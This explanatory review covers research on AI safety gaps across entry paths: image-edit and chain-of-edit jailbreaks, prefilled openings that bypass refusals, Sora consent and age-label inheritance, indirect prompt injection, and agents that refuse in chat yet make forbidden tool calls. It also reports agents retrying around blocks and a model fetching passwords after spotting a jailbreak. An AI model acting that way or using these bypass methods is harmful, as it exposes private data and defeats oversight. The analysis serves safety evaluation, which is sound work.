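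All three API systems responded strongly to sexual images. GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images in this category and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones, while Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. The 14.8% figure means that GPT blocked at least 140 of the 180 neutral and risk-reducing edits to unsafe sexual images, so the image was often enough to trigger a block regardless of the instruction.

Yang and colleagues think the likely reason is that companies have used nudity detectors for more than a decade. Nudity is also usually visible in the pixels, whereas the meaning of a symbol or a political slogan depends on context. OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5 fit this explanation, because its filters provided most of the protection against sexual content but much less of it against political content. The result shows that an edit function can respond to the starting image when the provider has a filter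 that recognizes the problem. But a nudity detector wouldn't help with the politician's sign, because the picture contains nothing objectionable before or after the edit.

### Qwen with and without its API

Because Alibaba publishes the Qwen editing model, the researchers could compare Alibaba's API with a local copy of the model it is based on. The local copy blocked none of the 5,940 requests. The API blocked 1.7% of requests on safe images and 11.8% on unsafe ones, always by returning an error rather than an explicit refusal. If the two run the same model, all the visible protection comes from the software around it, and a company that downloads the model gets none of it unless it adds its own.

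In the table, the API's block rate depended on the image and barely changed with the wording of the instruction. On safe images, the API blocked 1.5% of neutral instructions and 2.1% of openly unsafe ones. On unsafe images, it blocked 12.0% and 12.3%. Gemini and GPT showed the opposite pattern. The paper attributes the API's blocks to basic text filtering, which seems inconsistent with these rates.

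Sexual images again account for a large share of the blocks, nearly half of all those on unsafe images. The API blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual images. Alibaba may have put a nudity filter in front of the model. This is a guess, because the errors don't show their cause, but random technical failures would not have matched the content of the images so closely.

### Images made by AI

Yang and colleagues found no sign that the systems treated AI-made images as already safe. A system that did so should have allowed more edits to them, but for Gemini, GPT and the local Qwen model, the share of requests allowed differed by less than two percentage points between AI-made and human-made images. Qwen's API was slightly stricter with AI-made ones.

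This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that editing systems relax their checks because a picture came from an AI. But the test used images from an existing collection, so no system was editing a picture it had just generated and approved in the same conversation. A provider might record such an approval and skip a later check because of it, and the test would not have detected that.

The study recorded only whether each system returned an edited image, not what the image showed. A system may accept an openly unsafe instruction and still produce a harmless image, so the 18.4% of such instructions that GPT allowed may not all have led to harmful images. The researchers also didn't ask the systems to generate comparable images from text, so their results can't show whether editing is less protected than generation.

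### Is editing less protected than generation?

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. The researchers wrote 781 descriptions of images that a system should not produce and turned each into four tasks: generate the image from text, edit an existing image into it, combine several images into it, or generate an image and then edit it over several turns. When a task had more than one part, they designed each part to look harmless on its own. This directly tests the case of a pre-approved image, whereas EditSafetyBench mostly tests whether a system notices an image that is already unsafe.

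Three AI models judged the results, and their average ratings closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample. The table gives the rate of harmful results for the two commercial systems and two of the open models.

| System | Generate from text | Edit one image | Combine images | Edit over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
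| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | Not tested | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | Not tested | 60.2% |

Both commercial systems produced harmful images more often when editing than when generating from text. With 781 targets, chance could explain GPT-5's difference of 2.6 percentage points, but is less likely to explain Gemini's 7.6. Editing over several turns comes closest to testing how a system treats its own earlier output, and both systems also did worse on this than on generation. Combining images was GPT-5's weakest task but made no difference for Gemini.

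Every refusal by the commercial systems in these tests was a block by the surrounding system rather than an explanation from the model itself. This suggests that the differences between generation and editing depend mostly on what the filters examine on each path. For both companies, though, the gap between the two paths is modest compared with how often either one produced harmful images. If Gemini's editing path had matched its generation path exactly, it would still have produced a harmful result for 44% of these requests.

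All eight open models that could edit show the opposite pattern, producing fewer harmful results when editing than when generating. According to Lee and colleagues, open models produce an image whether or not the request is safe, so a harmless result may just mean that the model failed to carry out the edit, and these models are probably not safer editors. Generating a scene from a full description may be easier for them than making a precise change to an existing picture. If so, they could produce more harmful edits as they improve, even if their safeguards stay the same.

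Peng and colleagues were more pessimistic about editing, which was the weakest of the seven tasks in their benchmark. But they used different requests for editing and generation, so the editing requests may have been harder to handle safely. BAGEL did worse at editing than at generation in their benchmark but better in *UniSAFE*, so the answer for that model depends on which requests the researchers chose.

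In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a series of edits could lead four commercial services to make images they had refused to make directly. Success rates ranged from 27.6% to 62.3%.

### Newer models and a combined check

Providers have since replaced the commercial image models in these benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the company's latest version on November 4, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* describes a successor to the Gemini model that both Yang's and Lee's teams tested. The percentages may not reflect current rates for either company.

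OpenAI's combined analysis of image and prompt, which could catch the politician's sign, is also recent. The company lists it for Images 2.5, released in September 2026, but not for Images 2.0, released in April. The earlier monitor received both text and images, so it may have analyzed them together to some extent.

The published results don't show how much the combined analysis helps. In OpenAI's test, 1.64% of adversarial prompts to Images 2.0 produced a forbidden image that wasn't blocked, compared with 1.09% for the larger Images 2.5 model. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't report edits separately but groups image-based requests with religious satire, false depictions of real people and attempts to get around the safeguards. In that mixed category, the share fell from 2.08% to 1.64%. Google DeepMind, by contrast, scores its model's abilities separately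 for generation and editing. Until OpenAI divides its safety results in the same way, outsiders can't tell whether its edit function still lets through more forbidden images than its generator does.

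## What do continue, extend and remix functions inherit from the original?

A continued text, or an extended or remixed clip, inherits content from the original. It may also inherit the result of an earlier safety check, the consent of the people shown, an age restriction, and the rules in force when the original was made. The provider has to decide which of these should carry over and which the system should check again.

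Suppose a dance school uploads a photograph of two pupils, one of them 17, and has an AI product turn it into a ten-second video. Both pupils agreed to appear in an advertisement for a summer course, and the product's filter approved the video. A year later, a stranger finds the video in a public feed and asks for a remix in which the dancers advertise beer.

The filter approved a clip of two people dancing in a studio, so its approval is of little use now. The pupils' consent doesn't cover beer either. Pre-approved images have the same problem when someone edits them. The age restriction now matters more, and the new setting may lead a classifier to estimate a higher age for the younger dancer. A remix therefore needs a new check for permissions but should normally keep the original's restrictions, because remixing doesn't remove the reason for them. But mistakes carry over too. If the filter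 had wrongly labeled an adult dancer as a child, every later version would be restricted until somebody corrected the label.

The original's content always carries over, so an extension, like an edit, can combine two harmless parts into a harmful whole. For example, a shop's training video might show an employee putting her phone in her pocket. An extension in which a guard leads her away is harmless by itself, but joining it to the first clip makes a real woman look like a thief.

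### Continuing a reply and starting one

With text, the way the model resumes also matters. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. When someone pastes a chapter into a chat and asks for the next page, the model starts a new reply, even though the story continues, and it can decline in its first sentence. When continuing a reply, the model instead picks up from an opening that the software gives it. The model may have written that opening itself before a connection failed, or, on some APIs, the developer's software may have supplied it.

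Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed why this matters for refusals. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the chat versions their makers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Given 330 harmful instructions, each chat model opened its reply with one or two stock phrases, such as "I cannot", about 96% of the time.

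The researchers then had the original models, which had no safety training, continue from a refusal phrase. Llama's rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had already learned from ordinary language that a text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies.

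To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, they measured how differently the chat and original versions of each model predicted the next token at each position in a harmful answer. They used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the chat model's probability for a token and q is the original model's. It is zero when the two models agree. If all other words count as a single alternative, raising the chance of a refusing first word from 5% to 95% gives a divergence of about 2.65 using natural logarithms, while raising the chance of a later word from 88% to 90% gives about 0.002. In both pairs of models, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

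Far into a harmful answer, the chat models predicted much the same words as models without refusal training. When the researchers had the chat models continue harmful answers, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to more than half as the part already written grew longer.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how companies train models. People who write example answers rarely write ones that start with harmful advice and then refuse. A later stage of training rewards or penalizes the model's own replies, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized for it. The model has the same refusal training on every entry path, but on a continue path it may start writing after the point where that training has most of its effect.

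Their remedy was to train on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which often made the models more robust. Those models were small and are now old, but more recent work suggests the weakness has not disappeared. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe wording at each position in 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th positions, average suppression was 3.3 with a standard training method and 9.0 with a staged one. Developers can therefore train models to refuse further into a reply, but standard training doesn't ensure this.

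A model may also recognize a harmful reply while continuing to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into a half-written reply and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The signal of harm was much clearer there than at the reply's own words, and it grew stronger as the reply went on. A provider could use such a signal to check a continuation partway through, much as OpenAI's classifiers monitor activity inside a model while it writes. But the signal stops the reply only if the provider uses it to trigger a refusal or a block.

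### Providers that no longer accept a supplied opening

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that interfaces that let the caller write the opening of a reply can make harmful answers far more common. The effect ranged from very large for some providers' models to negligible for others.

Two large providers have since withdrawn this function from their newer models. Anthropic ended it with Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, but its smaller Haiku models did not follow until Haiku 5.5 on October 7. Google ended it in July with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the change applies to all future Gemini models. The restriction also covers Google's cloud platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

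Neither company presents the change as a safety measure. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says newer Claude models follow instructions well enough that most developers no longer need to supply an opening. Many did so for harmless reasons, such as forcing a format or skipping an introduction. But Anthropic also lists getting around unnecessary refusals as a former use, so it knew that a supplied opening could affect whether Claude refused.

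When a reply breaks off, Anthropic now advises developers to quote the unfinished text in a new user message and ask the model to continue. The model then starts a new reply and can decline in its first sentence, where refusal training is strongest. That should make the path safer, though Anthropic's guide includes no measurements of the effect.

Some providers still offer the function. Anthropic's earlier models accept a supplied opening, so two models on the same API can treat the same request differently. DeepSeek's *FIM Completion API (Beta)* describes a text-completion function for the company's current models. Huawei Cloud also supports continuing an opening that the caller writes, and its guide, updated in August 2026, suggests using this to complete code, stories and emails. These are ordinary uses, and a programmer who needs a half-written line finished may have no equally convenient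 alternative.

Google's restriction also affects some developers who never changed models. Since October, Google has automatically sent requests for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, so a request with a supplied opening that used to work under the old name should now return an error.

### What Sora's testers found

OpenAI's Sora documents describe in detail how the company handled inheritance for video. Those rules are no longer in effect, because OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026.

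Before OpenAI released the first version in December 2024, external testers in nine countries tried to produce forbidden content with it. From September to December, they tested more than 15,000 generations. They typed prompts, uploaded images and videos, and modified clips with the storyboard, recut, remix and blend tools.

The testers found that they could turn permitted media into forbidden content. They developed some generations into content that a single prompt could not have produced. They also showed that the product needed stronger filters to stop users from turning harmless uploads into erotic, violent or deepfake videos. OpenAI used the results to add protections and adjust its filters before release.

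OpenAI did not publish how often this happened, so the testing shows that the risk was real but not how large it was or which tool was worst. Its published test for nudity and suggestive content used about 200 forbidden samples. Input checks caught 97.25% of them, and adding output checks raised this only to 97.59%, a difference of about one sample. OpenAI did not report results for remixes separately from new videos.

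For some topics, including deceptive content, one of Sora's filters used a language model to check the upload, prompt and output together. OpenAI was therefore using a combined check for video almost two years before it listed one for Images 2.5. Such checks are easier to add to video because they can run during the several seconds users already wait for a clip.

OpenAI was more cautious with the next version. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora 2 launched on September 30, 2025 without video-to-video generation. This avoided the inheritance problem without solving it, and also blocked harmless work, such as adding a few seconds to a clip of one's own garden. In March 2026, OpenAI began letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends. The table shows how the rules changed.

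| Starting material | First Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 | Sora 2, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an adult | A subset of users, with close monitoring | Restricted if photorealistic | Permitted if the uploader declares consent; stricter limits than for characters |
| Photograph that seems to show a minor | No image-to-video if the child looks real | Tighter limits on everything made from it | Stricter limits than for other photographs of people |
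| Existing video | Remix and other tools; uploads showing people only for a subset of users | No video-to-video generation | Not covered by the March announcement |
| Consented likeness ("character", at first "cameo") | Not offered | Permitted with the person's opt-in | Permitted, with optional stricter settings |

### Age limits that follow the picture

The clearest case of an inherited restriction is Sora 2's rule on minors. When a classifier detected a possible minor in an uploaded image or video, OpenAI restricted everything that users later generated from it. The limits were stricter than those for users under 18, and they applied to adult accounts too because they depended on who appeared in the upload.

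Such a rule is only as reliable as the classifier it relies on. OpenAI tested the first Sora's age classifier on nearly 5,000 images. It missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children. It also labeled as children 36 of 1,370 realistic adults and 323 of 1,050 fictional children, such as cartoon characters, whom the rules allowed in nonsexual content.

If each new version inherits the original picture's age label, it also inherits any error in that label. An adult whom the classifier mistook for a child would face the tighter limits in every version, while a child whom it missed would get no extra protection unless a later check corrected the label. Running the same classifier again might not help much, because it could easily make the same mistake about the same face. OpenAI warned that age classifiers may underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, in which case inherited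 restrictions would affect those people more often.

A check on the finished video gives some independent protection. The first Sora's output classifiers examined two frames per second and blocked the whole video if they classified it as unsafe, so they could catch a sexual or violent scene even if the upload had the wrong label.

### Whose consent carries over?

People usually consent to a particular use of their image, and a file doesn't show which use they agreed to. Sora's characters addressed this by linking consent to a person instead of a picture. A user could create a character from their own appearance and voice, decide who could use it, and withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included the character, even other people's drafts, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

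Photographs came with much weaker evidence of consent. Under the March 2026 rules, the uploader only had to declare that the people shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). A woman in a holiday photograph might never have heard of Sora, and would have had no character settings to object with. OpenAI therefore had good reason to allow less with photographs than with characters, even though both could produce a video of the same woman. It published that difference but did not give this reason for it.

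By March, people with characters could also switch on stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance or kept them out of embarrassing situations. These settings make consent more specific than a yes or no. In the dance school example, a pupil could agree to appear in other users' videos but rule out anything embarrassing. The pupil would need a more specific setting to rule out beer advertisements.

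OpenAI's tests show that strict rules on likeness don't have to block more harmless content. Sora 2's filters stopped 98.4% of forbidden sexual content that used someone's likeness and let through 97.6% of the harmless content in the same category. For sexual content that did not use a likeness, the figures were 96.0% and 96.2%. The two sets of test prompts may have differed in difficulty, though, and OpenAI did not report results for characters and uploaded photographs separately.

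Withdrawing consent is simple for future videos but harder for existing ones. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement whether a withdrawal would automatically block further versions of an existing video. The person shown could delete the video inside Sora, but not copies already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can upload it to another company's product, which has no access to Sora's consent settings.

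Labels help only partly. All Sora videos carried metadata recording their origin, but that doesn't show what the people in the video agreed to. The first Sora also let paying users download clips without the visible watermark, after artists complained that the watermark limited how they could use their work. OpenAI later required a watermark on videos made from photographs of people whenever users shared them.

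### Old originals under new rules

Sora's rules on photographs of adults changed twice in about 15 months, so two similar clips could have been made under very different rules. If a provider judged each remix by the rules in force when the original was made, it would have to enforce several sets of rules at once. Users could also search for originals from a more permissive period to remix. It is safer to judge every new request by the current rules.

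This can be hard on people in the middle of a project, such as a filmmaker who can no longer extend a scene that was acceptable when she began. The provider could reduce the harm by leaving her existing scenes in place, unless they are dangerous in themselves, and applying the new rule only to additions. When rules become looser, the original terms of consent should still carry over, because someone who agreed to appear under narrow rules has not agreed to whatever the provider permits later.

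A continuation may also run on a different model from the original. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to another model, Anthropic removes the reasoning saved from earlier turns. Anthropic restricts such transfers partly because less capable models may have weaker safeguards.

Anthropic also checks whether saved reasoning still belongs to the conversation that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its API compares the system prompt, tools and earlier messages with the originals. If any of them has changed, the API returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning and continue. The check applies to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but for four other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

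The check is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic does not describe it as a way to enforce refusals, but the same principle would suit safety approvals. A system could reuse an earlier approval if the content, the request and the rules were all unchanged, and run a new check if any of them differed. Extending or remixing content always changes at least one of them, so reusing an approval could save time when a user reopens a finished clip but not when a user adds to it.

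### Extending video today

Google's Gemini Omni Flash, a model that generates and edits video, became generally available in August 2026 with a function that extends a clip from its last moment. Developers can call the function directly or ask for an extension in a prompt. A safeguard attached only to the function would miss extensions requested in a prompt, so the system has to recognize an extension from what the request does.

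Google announced the function in its release notes without explaining whether a clip's age restrictions or limits on consent also apply to its extension. The image benchmarks by Yang's and Lee's teams don't show this because they covered still pictures. OpenAI's Sora tests don't establish it for Google either, since Google's filters may examine different material. Testing it would require making the same extension requests for restricted and unrestricted clips, then recording whether the restriction still has an effect after the original clip ends.

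## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse when it acts as an agent?

A model that refuses a request in chat will sometimes carry it out when it has tools. The result can be an action, whereas editing, extending and remixing produce something for a person to look at. In one matched test of five open models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. There is less evidence for current commercial models because their makers mostly test chat and agents with different tasks.

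### What changes when a model can act

Suppose a manager asks an AI model which of her employees have been seeing a therapist. In a chat app the model has no records to consult, so it can only write a reply. If her company has connected the model to its health insurance portal, the model can look up the claims with a tool call, which is usually a function name and a few values. The records leave the database as soon as the call runs, even if the model then writes a refusal.

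The agent will probably split the job into steps. Listing the staff, opening the claims system and sorting claims by type all look like ordinary office work, so a check that evaluates each call separately may approve them all.

Instructions can also come from someone other than the user. A claim form might contain a sentence telling whoever processes it to email the whole folder to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it works more often than an attack typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. For attacks hidden in outside content, the rate was 3.77%, which OpenAI reports Astra reduced to 0.21%. The direct and hidden attacks came from different test sets, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Repeated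 attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

A filter on the agent's replies would miss the lookup, so a check has to examine the tool call before it runs. OpenAI's monitor for Astra examines actions, but it runs alongside the agent, and the company warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a stricter check called Auto-review, in which a second model can block certain commands before they run.

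A block is of limited use if the agent looks for a way around it. In OpenAI's tests at maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get past an Auto-review denial 5% of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the software, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that might have stopped the workarounds.

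### When the text declines but the tool call goes ahead

In 2024, researchers found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors even though the model refused the same requests in chat. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six newer models for this kind of mismatch in simulated organizations across six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each field had seven scenarios that invited a forbidden action, five with jailbreak techniques and two with plain requests, and two harmless scenarios as controls.

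The researchers varied the wording of the request, the system prompt and the monitoring of tool calls, and ran every combination three times. This produced 17,420 usable records for about $120 in API fees. The 13,533 records that involve a forbidden action come from only 84 different requests (42 scenarios in two wordings), so the study is narrower than it sounds.

They counted a run as a gap when the model attempted at least one forbidden tool call, but its final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools. The table shows how often this happened and the share of runs without any forbidden call, which they scored as safe.

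| Model | Safe, neutral prompt | Safe, with a safety reminder | Safe, when urged to use tools | Gap, neutral prompt | Forbidden call and personal data in the reply, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 46% |
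| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 57% |

The gap in the paper's title, where a model refuses in its reply but still makes the forbidden call, is uncommon except in GPT-5.2. When someone urged that model to use its tools, 211 of its 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. Every model, though, more often made the forbidden call and then passed on the data in its reply, where a filter could have detected it.

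Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text only after all the tool calls had finished, so a model could look up the records, notice that they were private and decline to share them. They accept this but argue that the lookup is already a violation, which is reasonable in the therapist example. They are less convincing when they treat the small number of calls as evidence against this explanation. Of the 219 gaps that remained with a safety reminder, 167 involved a single forbidden call, which is also what we would expect if the model looked up the records once and then declined to share them.

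One of Claude's failures shows how a model can rely on safeguards that aren't always present. In its reasoning, Claude identified a jailbreak attempt and resolved not to help. It then requested four passwords and access keys anyway because it assumed the tools' access controls would stop anything improper. The controls did block the requests in that run, but nothing would have blocked them in the unmonitored version.

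Blocking forbidden calls reduced the share of runs that exposed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models didn't attempt fewer of these calls, which the paper presents as the lack of a deterrent effect. But the design could hardly have detected deterrence, because a model learned about the block only after attempting a forbidden call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe.

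The simulated tools had no logins and returned all their data regardless of the request, whereas a real hospital database would normally check who was asking. The scoring also judged each call separately, so it could miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps. These rates describe what models attempt under pressure with few other barriers, so they aren't estimates of how often an office assistant exposes private records.

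### Models that look safe because they seldom act

Claude's safe rate was 80%, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but every run without a tool call counted as safe. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of its runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models had safe rates between 11% and 24%. Claude's was about 23%, because it used tools in 26 of every 100 runs and broke no rule in about six of those.

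Declining to use a tool is often the right answer to a harmful request, so leaving out runs with no tool calls excludes the clearest refusals. An agent that refused 95 of 100 harmful requests without calling a tool and failed on the other five would score 0% on this measure. The results therefore don't show that Claude is no safer than the others. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that read data also counted as forbidden, so few runs with a tool call could have counted as safe.

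If the model also stays idle when the request is harmless, it is safe but a poor agent. The control scenarios can't show whether this is true of Claude. It broke no rules in 648 harmless runs, but a model that never opened a tool would also have broken none.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how often some open models call a tool for harmful and harmless requests. Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, called a tool for 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called a tool for 40% of harmless requests, so it was less likely to act when the request was harmful. But Llama 3.1 70B called a tool for 83% of the harmless requests, which suggests that part of Command R7B's low rate of unsafe actions comes from a general reluctance to act.

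DeepSeek's results in *Mind the GAP* show that the overall safe rate can be misleading. Urging the model to use tools raised its safe rate from 21% to 50%, while the rate fell for the other five models. Most of the increase came from runs in which DeepSeek made no tool call, which rose from 7% to 35% of the total. Among the runs that did use tools, the safe rate rose only from 14% to 22%. Nobody knows why encouragement made DeepSeek use its tools less.

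For the other models, the system prompt had a large effect in the expected direction. GPT-5.2 was safe in 16% of runs when the prompt urged it to use its tools and in 73% when the prompt included a safety reminder. The developer often writes the system prompt for an agent, so two companies could build agents on the same model and get very different protection.

### A bank transfer with and without tools

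*Mind the GAP* took the text and the tool calls from the same runs and had no separate chat test. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) included one. It tested two open models on requests to move money, under a rule that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. It ran each model as a chatbot with no tools and as an agent that could make transfers in a simulated bank. One version of the bank let forbidden transfers through, and the other blocked them.

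The researchers distinguish unsafe speech, attempted action and completed effect. An assistant that tells a customer how to split a $2,000 payment to get around a limit has produced unsafe speech. One that requests the full $2,000 and is blocked has attempted an action, and one that sends $1,000 twice has completed an effect. A bank that counted only completed transfers would miss the blocked attempt and might think the model had followed the rule.

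| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B as agent | Mistral 7B as agent | Mistral 7B in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | None reported |
| Reframed as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | None reported |
| Requiring arithmetic | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claiming special authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The agent columns count forbidden transfers, attempted or completed, and the chat column counts unsafe advice. Llama gave no unsafe advice in chat. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but in emergencies Mistral broke the rule as often without tools as with them.

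The chat condition is also an easier test. A chatbot that can't transfer money can do little but refuse a transfer request, so it may be refusing as much because it lacks the tool as because it is following the rule. The rise from 0% to 85% is therefore a poor measure of how much safety the model lost.

The experiment also does not support the paper's claim that completed effects were much rarer than attempts. For requests requiring arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. These figures seem to share a base of 100 runs, half of them in the version that blocked every forbidden transfer. If so, Llama completed a forbidden transfer in 41 of the 50 runs where it could, which is also 82%, and the lower overall completion rate comes from the experiment's design. It is still true that a block can hide an attempt from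 anyone who looks only at outcomes.

The study's 1,500 runs come from 250 prompts, each given to two models in three settings. Yu and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' replies, so the two agent settings should start with the same tool call, and each should add little information beyond the other. The published margins of error, mostly between 6 and 9 points, are therefore probably too narrow. The study shows that tools can expose a failure that chat doesn't, but it used a single simulated banking task and two models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't establish how common such failures are in today's products.

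### The same requests in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions with tools, and tested five open models. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that requested protected data or skipped a required approval. On harmless requests, these rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

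| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat is therefore some evidence of how the model will act as an agent. All five models made unsafe calls less often for requests they had refused in chat than for those they had not, and Llama did so less than half as often. But refusal rates in chat are a poor guide to which model is the safest agent. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests, yet Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on one it had refused.

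Counting only the refusals that failed to carry over also leaves out changes in the other direction. Mistral did not refuse 57% of the harmful requests in chat, but it made an unsafe call for only 35% of them when it had tools. The rate fell from 37% to 17% for Gemma and from 33% to 11% for Command R7B. By this count, three of the five models look safer as agents, but Qwen looks much worse, with a rise from 25% to 54%. Neither count is a complete measure, because a model with tools may avoid the forbidden call and still help in its written reply.

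The wording of the requests also changed along with the tools. The chat requests didn't mention tools, while the other requests named specific ones, so a model might have been responding to an instruction to use a tool.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these influences in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They tested eight open models on tasks from the public benchmark AgentHarm, keeping the text of each request fixed and changing the setting one step at a time. Telling a model that it was an agent, without giving it tools, made little difference, with refusal changing by between −2 and +8 points. When the models could see the tools but were told to answer in conversation, refusal fell in all eight, by 6 to 39 points in the version without a conflicting order to call a tool. When they were explicitly ordered to act, refusal fell by 16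 to 84 points. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 94% of the tasks to refusing 10%, while Gemma 4 12B still refused 78%.

When the researchers added tools, they also switched from having an AI judge score the model's replies to searching its tool calls for the harmful function. If they counted a model that helped only in prose as having refused, the true fall in refusals would be larger than reported. Even so, the results suggest that much of the effect comes from having the tool available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

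### Why a refusal may not carry over

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that companies have mostly trained models to write refusals, and that choosing a tool is a partly separate decision that this training affects less. Their tests can't confirm this because they recorded only the models' outputs. Rodríguez et al. and Gupta et al. also examined activity inside the models they tested.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, but it took a stronger signal of harm to trigger a refusal. The models seem to have detected harm about as well as in chat but refused less readily.

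Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with refusal that was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models. Unsafe calls were more likely when the pattern was weaker. In a randomly chosen pair of one unsafe run and one safe run, the unsafe run had the weaker pattern 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. But restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma.

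Most of those improvements came from the models making no tool call. When the altered models did use a tool on a harmful request, the call was still unsafe in at least 80% of cases. So the signal appears to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. Removing the signal also made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, so it doesn't simply turn refusal on or off.

### What the companies' own tests cover

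OpenAI and Anthropic both test agents for misuse, but rarely with the requests they use to test chat. A system card that Anthropic published in February 2026 covers harmful chat requests and the malicious use of agents in separate chapters. OpenAI's evaluations of Astra as an agent draw on difficult conversations from OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT with outside services connected. Astra took fewer harmful actions than Sol in these tests, but they compare the two models only as agents and don't show whether Astra refuses more reliably in chat.

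OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares how ChatGPT's agent and o3, a model from the same family, responded to the same harmful requests, which combined text and images. The agent responded more safely in five of six categories. Because the two are different models, training could explain the result as easily as the entry path.

A model's behavior as an agent can change separately from its behavior in chat, so retesting a new version only in chat can miss changes. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5's general handling of harmful requests comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

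Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave somewhat more bad responses to single harmful messages than other recent Claude models did. The safety instructions in the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website improved the results, but an agent that runs under a developer's own prompt doesn't get those instructions.

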